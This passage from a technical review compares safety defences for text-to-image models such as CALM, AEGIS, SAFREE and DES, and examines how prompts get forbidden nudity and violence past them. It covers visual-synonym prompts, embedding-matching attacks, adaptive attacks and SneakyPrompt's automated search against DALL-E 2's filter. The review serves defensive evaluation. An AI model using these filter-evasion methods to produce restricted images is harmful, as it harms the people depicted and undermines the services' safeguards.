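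CALM also intervenes in the first 30% of the denoising steps. It compares the denoiser's predictions for the unsafe and harmless terms and subtracts from the picture whatever points towards the unsafe side. In a small test, the text edit evidently provided most of the protection. Over three trials of 30 prompts each, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against the full method, 10.0% without the denoising correction, and 28.9% without the text edit. When a single global subspace replaced the whole method, they succeeded 45.6% of the time.

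In the main test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CALM did better than SAFREE against every attack:

| Attack prompts | No defence | Safe-CLIP | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 79.7% | 58.2% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 80.2% | 56.9% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 96.2% | 62.4% | 60.3% | 18.2% |

Ordinary pictures hardly changed, with an FID of 24.7 against 24.5. The exact word pairs mattered somewhat. When two other language models wrote the pairs, MMA-Diffusion's success rate was 12.2% with one and 21.3% with the other.

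There is less evidence that CALM solves the problem that motivated it. Park and colleagues measured how well a simplified version preserved harmless embeddings and show sample pictures from safety-adjacent prompts, but they do not report how often such pictures came out right. They also did not test against an attacker who knows the word pairs, and they acknowledge that such attacks remain a challenge.

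### The comparison in *AEGIS*

None of these papers tested its defence on visual synonyms. *AEGIS* tested several of the defences on them, along with its own, which acts inside the denoiser. The table shows success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID scores are for the versions set up to block nudity.

| Defence | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, visual synonyms | Violence, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, visual synonyms | FID |
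|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 98% | 49% | 65% | 68.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 65% | 49% | 4% | 5% | 67.3 |
| SAFREE | 77% | 44% | 8% | 8% | 68.1 |
| SafeGuider | 22% | 37% | 10% | 11% | 68.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1% | 17% | not given | 23% | 77.4 |
| AEGIS | 9% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 69.0 |

The results for nudity partly support the argument that visual synonyms get past text-side defences. SafeGuider and AdvUnlearn both let through more visual synonyms than Ring-A-Bell prompts. But Safe-CLIP and SAFREE let through fewer, although their designers did not have visual synonyms in mind.

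The results in the violence columns contradict the general claim that text-side defences don't work against visual synonyms. If a phrase such as "spilled red paint" had an innocent embedding, Safe-CLIP should leave it unchanged, yet Safe-CLIP cut the success rate from 65% to 5%. The defences may have reacted to violent wording left over from the original prompts.

A defence could also produce few unsafe pictures by spoiling anything red. *AEGIS* tested for this with harmless look-alikes, such as chopped tomatoes, and measured how well the pictures matched the prompts. On the violence look-alikes, Stable Diffusion scored 33.3 without a defence, 32.4 with Safe-CLIP, 30.6 with SAFREE and 34.8 with AEGIS. SAFREE therefore probably did some damage. A defence has no obvious way to make a picture of tomatoes match its prompt better than the undefended model does, so with five prompts per category,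 AEGIS's higher score is probably noise, and the smaller differences may be too.

The success rates for nudity also depend heavily on what counts as nudity, because the researchers included bare feet, armpits and bellies. AdvUnlearn's 17% on visual synonyms comes from 26 detected body parts, 20 of which were feet, armpits or bellies. If only genitals, buttocks and female breasts count, NudeNet detected 116 without a defence, 52 with Safe-CLIP, 26 with SAFREE, 6 with AdvUnlearn and 4 with AEGIS. AEGIS's large lead over AdvUnlearn nearly disappears on this count, but AdvUnlearn's picture quality is still clearly worse.

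Part of AEGIS's advantage over the older defences also comes from having had relevant examples. Its designers used 60 visual synonyms per category, written by the same method as the test prompts, to help choose which attention heads to steer. When they trained AdvUnlearn on visual synonyms, the success rate of attacks against it fell from 17% to zero for nudity and from 23% to 7% for violence. They say that such gains came "at a clear utility cost", but only the violence version's FID worsened, from 78.4 to 82.9, while the nudity version's improved from 77.4 to 70.2.

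Other papers give very different figures for the same defences. Ring-A-Bell succeeded against SAFREE 77% of the time in both *AEGIS* and Ahn and Jung's paper, but 28% in Park and colleagues' paper. The papers did not use the same set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, and they may have counted nudity differently.

### Steering the denoiser instead

An edit to the embedding happens once, before the picture exists. AEGIS acts at every denoising step. Let v be the output of a selected attention head, and a the direction of the same head's output for an openly unsafe reference prompt, scaled to length 1. AEGIS replaces v with

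v′ = v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · a

where ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β))

Here α sets the strength of the push, and ω scales it according to how similar the head's output is to the reference. The value of ω is 0 when there is no similarity, 0.5 when the similarity is half of β, and 1 when it is β or more. For nudity, α is 6 and β is 0.01, so a head output of length 10 gets a push of length 30 if its similarity is 0.005, and 60 if its similarity is 0.01 or more.

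In a service that banned ducks, the reference might be "a photo of a duck". A prompt for a wooden decoy could pass the text stage unchanged, and the correction would start once the half-finished picture began to resemble a duck. This delay helps against an attacker, but it works against a user who only wants a picture of a decoy, because the correction depends on what the picture looks like, not on why the user asked for it.

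The extra work is modest. A picture took 3.99 seconds instead of 3.11, against 4.43 for SAFREE.

Defences that change the denoiser don't always work. ESD, for example, let through 80% of the visual synonyms for nudity. ConceptPrune and CAD, which disable selected parts of the denoiser, let through only 11% and 12%, fewer than any of the text-side defences. Neither method used visual synonyms to choose those parts, so their results support *AEGIS*'s basic idea more independently than its own score does.

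### How AEGIS fared against an adapted attack

The designers of AEGIS also simulated an attacker who knows which heads it steers. The attacker adjusts a few tokens at the end of the prompt to minimise

δ · L_evade + (1 − δ) · L_stay

L_evade is high when the selected heads respond as they do to the reference, and L_stay is high when the prompt's embedding has moved far from the original. Raising δ puts more weight on evasion.

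The search did keep the heads' activity low, but the attack success rate stayed near zero at every setting. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't avoid activating these heads and still get an unsafe picture.

The test is too weak to establish that, because nothing in its objective rewards an unsafe picture. L_stay only keeps the embedding near the original prompt's, and when δ was high the search largely failed to do even this, so some of the final prompts may have had little to do with the forbidden subject. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, by contrast, search directly for text that makes the protected denoiser draw forbidden content. Ahn and Jung ran UnlearnDiffAtk against DES, and its 18% rate was far above the rate for published prompts. *AEGIS* reports no such test, so its near-zero result is not comparable with the 18%.

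### When to check during generation

The timing of a check or correction matters if visual synonyms only come to resemble forbidden content in the intermediate steps. CALM corrects the picture during the first 30% of the steps. When Park and colleagues tried the middle 30% instead, the attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, though with so few prompts the difference could be chance. The attacks behind those prompts tend to put the unsafe meaning into the embedding from the start, which favours an early correction. The middle steps might well be better for visual synonyms, but nobody has tested CALM on them.

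AEGIS avoids this choice because its valves respond to the picture's current state at every step. However, the evidence that visual synonyms develop late comes only from *AEGIS*. A service that relied on a late check would also do most of the computation before detecting a reason to stop.

*DiSCO*, published in August 2026, checks the finished picture with NudeNet. If NudeNet flags it, the program tries additions to the prompt and draws a quick draft for each. It selects for drafts whose CLIP embeddings are close to those of 25 pictures that people labelled safe and far from those of 25 that they labelled unsafe. Across several models, defences and attacks, this lowered the attacks' average success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%. Repairing one prompt can take 180 drafts.

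NudeNet both triggers the repair and measures the result. A service that withheld every picture NudeNet flagged would score 0% on this test with almost no extra computation. The reason to use *DiSCO* is that the user still gets a picture, which is also the main reason to change an embedding instead of refusing the prompt.

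## Newer text encoders and services in public use

Most results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose only text encoder is CLIP. Many newer image generators combine CLIP with another encoder or don't use it, and companies run them with safety measures that outsiders can't inspect. These differences limit how far the older results apply to newer systems.

### Which encoders newer models use

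Stable Diffusion XL still relied on CLIP, using two versions together. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a language model from Google. *oboro* (2025), a paper on a smaller generator that uses T5, describes a rough division of labour in these mixed models, in which CLIP conveys the subject and style, while T5 conveys grammar, spatial relations and spelling. According to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), T5 supplies FLUX.1 with a vector for each token, up to 512 tokens, while CLIP contributes only a pooled embedding.

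Several recent models have no CLIP text encoder. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts pictures. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for this choice: Qwen2.5-VL had already learned to relate words to pictures, it was still good at language, and it accepts pictures as input, which makes image editing possible. AMD's *Instella-T2I* (2025) uses OLMo-1B, a small language model trained only on text.

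| Model | Released | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2022 | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | two versions of CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 | 2024 | CLIP and T5 |
| SANA1.5 | 2025 | Gemma 2, a language model |
| OmniGen2 | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Instella-T2I | 2025 | OLMo-1B |

Developers have not settled on a single replacement for CLIP's text encoder. *i1*, an open model from June 2026, tested T5Gemma, Qwen3 and FG-CLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP. It cut prompts off at 256 tokens for most encoders and 196 for FG-CLIP 2, compared with 76 for the original CLIP, so users can describe scenes in much more detail.

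A language model that would refuse a request in a chat may not block it when used as the text encoder for an image generator. The generator uses the model's internal vectors rather than its written reply, and those vectors can still represent the forbidden subject.

### How T5 learned language

Google trained T5 on text alone, by removing stretches of text and having the model fill the gaps. Given "A robin perched on the ___ of a red teapot and began to ___", it might have to supply "lid" and "sing". If x is the text with gaps and y₁, y₂ and so on are the missing tokens in order, training minimises

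−Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

This sum is small when the model gives each missing token a high probability.

During training, CLIP could match most captions to their pictures from the individual words. T5's training depends more on word order because the model has to fill in missing words, which often differ between a sentence about a robin on a teapot and one about a teapot on a robin. Wang and colleagues note that T5's encoder also has no causal mask, so the vector for every token can reflect the whole prompt. T5 is also much larger. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) puts the usual T5 encoder at about 4.7 billion parameters and the version of CLIP in its tests at 354 million.

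*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) concludes that the image model itself does much of the language understanding needed to compose a scene, and questions the trend towards ever larger encoders. The paper isn't about safety, but if the image model combines acceptable words into a forbidden scene, a check on the encoder's output could miss the problem whichever encoder the developer chose.

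### What a different encoder should change

Embedding matching depends on a particular encoder. If a nonsense string has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to "bird" in CLIP but only 0.2 in T5, a generator that uses T5 alone is unlikely to draw a bird. A generator that uses both encoders receives an embedding close to "bird" from CLIP but not from T5, so its output is hard to predict.

Using T5 instead of CLIP protects a service only against prompts made for another encoder. Anyone can download T5 too, and the general formula for embedding matching works with any encoder. It is a reasonable guess, still to be tested, that T5 may be harder to attack because its training never pulled together different captions that describe similar pictures.

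Visual synonyms rely on objects looking alike, not on a quirk of CLIP. A painted wooden decoy looks like a duck, so any encoder that correctly conveys "painted wooden decoy" should lead to a picture that looks like a duck. A better encoder might strengthen the resemblance because it can pass on more of the description.

### The same prompts on older and newer models

Two papers provide a rough test of these predictions. Each ran the same kinds of prompt on an early Stable Diffusion model and on FLUX.1 without a defence. *AEGIS* used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Ahn and Jung used version 1.5. The table gives their success rates for nudity.

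| Prompts | *AEGIS*, SD 1.4 | *AEGIS*, FLUX.1 | Ahn and Jung, SD 1.5 | Ahn and Jung, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 45% | 37% | not given | not given |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73% | 39% | 74% | 36% |
| P4D | not given | not given | 95% | 63% |
| SneakyPrompt | not given | not given | 45% | 37% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 86% | 98% | 89% |
| Visual synonyms | 98% | 85% | not given | not given |

On FLUX.1, the success rate of MMA-Diffusion, which matches CLIP's embeddings and excludes sensitive words, fell by about half in both papers. The rate for visual synonyms fell by only about an eighth. The rate for I2P prompts, which were not produced by an adversarial search, fell by nearly a fifth, so FLUX.1 is probably somewhat less likely to generate nudity in general. MMA-Diffusion's much larger drop is consistent with the match to CLIP's embeddings mattering less on FLUX.1.

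Ring-A-Bell's small loss doesn't contradict this. Its search can use openly sexual words, and T5 understands those too.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different version of CLIP. In *AEGIS*, MMA-Diffusion's success rate on this model was 31%, even lower than on FLUX.1. Changing to another version of CLIP may therefore disrupt much of the match, even without T5. But the success rate of visual synonyms for nudity also fell, to 54%, which a lost match can't explain. The model may have learned less about nudity from its training pictures. The success rate of visual synonyms for violence varied less, at 65% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 51% on 2.1 and 58% on FLUX.1.

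FLUX.1 still contains CLIP, so tests on it can't show what happens without CLIP. The closest thing to a direct test comes from Park and colleagues, who ran Ring-A-Bell prompts on four newer models. The prompts succeeded 70% of the time on SDXL, 73% on FLUX.1, 39% on SANA1.5 and 62% on OmniGen2, compared with 80% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SANA1.5 and OmniGen2 don't use CLIP as their text encoder, so prompts made with CLIP can produce forbidden images without it.

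It is less clear that a hidden meaning carried over, because the models may have responded to the sexual words in the prompts, as they would to any explicit request. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 79 prompts. A cleaner test would give a model without CLIP both random strings and garbled prompts with no recognisable trace of their subject, such as strings that make Stable Diffusion draw birds, and compare the results.

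### Whether text-side defences carry over

Park and colleagues repeated their study of unsafe directions with T5 and with OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, the larger of SDXL's two encoders. In both encoders, after a shared set of unsafe directions was removed, unsafe terms kept fewer of their neighbours in the embedding space than safety-adjacent and ordinary terms did. Terms kept fewer neighbours overall in T5 than in CLIP, so the same kind of edit may do more damage in T5. The problem that motivated their defence, CALM, therefore extends beyond one version of CLIP.

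Results for generated images were less uniform. CALM cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 39% to 17% on SANA1.5 and from 62% to 19% on OmniGen2, but only from 73% to 43% on FLUX.1. SAFREE, an older method that removes unsafe directions from a prompt's embedding, lowered the rate on FLUX.1 only from 73% to 72%. On OmniGen2 it lowered the rate from 62% to 33%, but the images also matched their prompts noticeably less well. FLUX.1 may be harder to protect partly because it has two encoders, and an edit has to remove the unsafe meaning from both.

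AEIOU is a detector that scores prompts using the text encoder's attention heads. When Wang and colleagues applied it to T5, it caught 97.3% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 1.0% of safe ones. The later layers were the most accurate in T5, whereas the middle layers were in CLIP.

The T5 version also caught 99.6% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. This is surprising, because those prompts match an explicit meaning in CLIP and there is no reason to expect the same in T5. They often contain fragments of sexual words, which T5 may recognise. But the detector's training data included adversarial prompts, so it may also have learned to flag garbled text whatever its meaning. The only version Wang and colleagues trained without adversarial prompts was for CLIP. Testing the T5 detector on garbled but harmless strings would help separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues ran their adaptive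 attacks only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the T5 version's resistance to an attacker who knows about the detector remains untested.

### Conflicting results on FLUX.1

The *AEGIS* defence steers selected attention heads inside the denoiser. FLUX.1's denoiser differs in passing text and picture through the same attention layers, so the researchers had to identify the relevant heads again. The defence then cut the success rate of visual synonyms from 85% to 40% for nudity and from 58% to 26% for violence. It was less effective than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it left success rates of 3% and 0%.

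Some of the FLUX.1 figures are unreliable. The paper reports the same success rate without a defence, 86.32%, for Ring-A-Bell's violence and nudity prompts. That rate matches 82 successes among the 95 nudity prompts, but no whole number of successes among the 235 violence prompts. The researchers probably copied the nudity figure into the violence row, so the apparent fall to 12.34% can't show how much the defence helped. Almost all the nudity rates with a defence are multiples of 1/67, while the rates without one fit sets of 100, 95 and 89 prompts, so the two groups of rates may come from different selections of prompts.

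The results for DES, which retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts away from their original embeddings, are harder to reconcile. Ahn and Jung report an attack success rate of 9.47% on FLUX.1 in their abstract. The four attacks in their main comparison average 8.86%, compared with 56.38% without a defence. Both DES figures are far above the 0.52% they achieved on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they would still make DES one of the best defences for FLUX.1. *AEGIS*, however, found that DES had almost no effect.

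| Defence on FLUX.1 | MMA-Diffusion, *AEGIS* | MMA-Diffusion, Ahn and Jung | Ring-A-Bell, *AEGIS* | Ring-A-Bell, Ahn and Jung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 36% | 86% | 89% |
| EraseAnything | 22% | 29% | 70% | 67% |
| DES | 42% | 7% | 87% | 11% |
| AEGIS | 7% | not given | 48% | not given |

The papers report fairly similar results for the unprotected model and EraseAnything, so different prompts or a different definition of nudity can't easily explain the gap for DES. The two teams more likely ran DES differently. Ahn and Jung retrained each of FLUX.1's text encoders separately. If the *AEGIS* researchers used a retrained CLIP but left T5 unchanged, T5 would still have passed the unsafe meaning to the denoiser. This is only a guess, but a defence for a mixed model does depend on covering every encoder.

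### An early automated attack on DALL-E 2

Tests on downloaded models leave out the safety measures that a company adds to its own service. In *SneakyPrompt*, a May 2023 preprint, Yang, Hui and colleagues set out to test these measures automatically on OpenAI's DALL-E 2, to which they could only submit prompts. They describe their attack as the first automated one of its kind.

For a blocked prompt t, SneakyPrompt looks for a new prompt p that meets two conditions. The service must return a picture M(p) instead of a refusal, and the picture must still fit the original prompt:

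cos(V(M(p)), E(t)) ≥ δ

Here V and E are CLIP's image and text encoders, and δ is a chosen threshold. The program replaces the words that a filter is likely to block, submits the result and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to choose the next attempt. MMA-Diffusion's basic objective uses only text embeddings, whereas this one also uses what the service returns. DALL-E 2 charged for each request, so the researchers tried to keep the number of attempts low.

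DALL-E 2 used a version of CLIP that OpenAI had not released. The researchers used a public version, assuming the two would behave similarly. Keeping an encoder private therefore offers limited protection if a similar one is public.

To illustrate its attack, SneakyPrompt added its own filter to DALL-E 2 to block cats and dogs, then replaced "cat" with invented words such as "thwif" and "mowwly", and "dog" with "legrfy". DALL-E 2 still drew cats and dogs. These examples are less impressive than they look because the rest of the sentence was unchanged. In one, the "thwif" was curled up on a cushion, and most people would guess that it was a cat. The generator might have drawn a cat from almost any invented word in that position. Running the same sentences with random strings would have shown how much the chosen words contributed.

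Yang and colleagues also used an automated search to get forbidden pictures past DALL-E 2's own filter. They report that none of the handwritten prompts from the 2022 study of Stable Diffusion's output checker could do this, and even against that checker the prompts succeeded only 23.51% of the time.

### Current filters and real misuse

In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that some prompts in ordinary language still get past current filters and produce restricted images.

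Real misuse is harder to connect with disguised wording. *AEGIS* cites news coverage from January 2024 of explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift that were viewed tens of millions of times. It also cites a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon from May 2023. These cases show that such pictures can do harm on a large scale, but the paper doesn't establish what prompts produced them. Someone may have used an innocent-looking prompt on a filtered service, or typed an explicit one into a downloaded model with no filter. Better recognition of hidden intent would help only against the innocent-looking prompt.

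### Why outside tests rarely show which layer failed

Mustafa and colleagues point out that companies don't publish the details of their moderation systems. A typical service checks both the prompt and the generated image, and either check can produce the same error message.

Suppose two services forbid pictures of birds, and a tester sends each of them the same 100 disguised requests:

| | Service A | Service B |
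|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter blocks | 40 | 0 |
| Generator draws something other than a bird | 50 | 50 |
| Generator draws a bird | 10 | 50 |
| Output checker blocks | 0 | 40 |
| **Tester receives** | **40 refusals, 50 harmless pictures, 10 birds** | **40 refusals, 50 harmless pictures, 10 birds** |

The results look identical from outside, but service A's output checker is useless, while service B has a useless prompt filter. A tester who recommended a better prompt filter to both would miss service A's more urgent problem.

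The ten birds got past every active check, but the result doesn't show which checks were active or whether any nearly blocked them. A harmless picture is also ambiguous, because the text encoder may have given the prompt a harmless meaning, or the service may have detected the hidden subject and changed the embedding.

The cat and dog demonstration avoided part of this problem. DALL-E 2 did not block requests for pets, so the researchers knew that any refusal of an ordinary request for one came from the filter they had added. Researchers can also tell which safety measure caused a result by adding and removing measures one at a time on a model they run themselves, as Wang and colleagues did with AEIOU and ESD. The result applies to the combination of model and safety measures they tested, and a company's private combination may behave quite differently.
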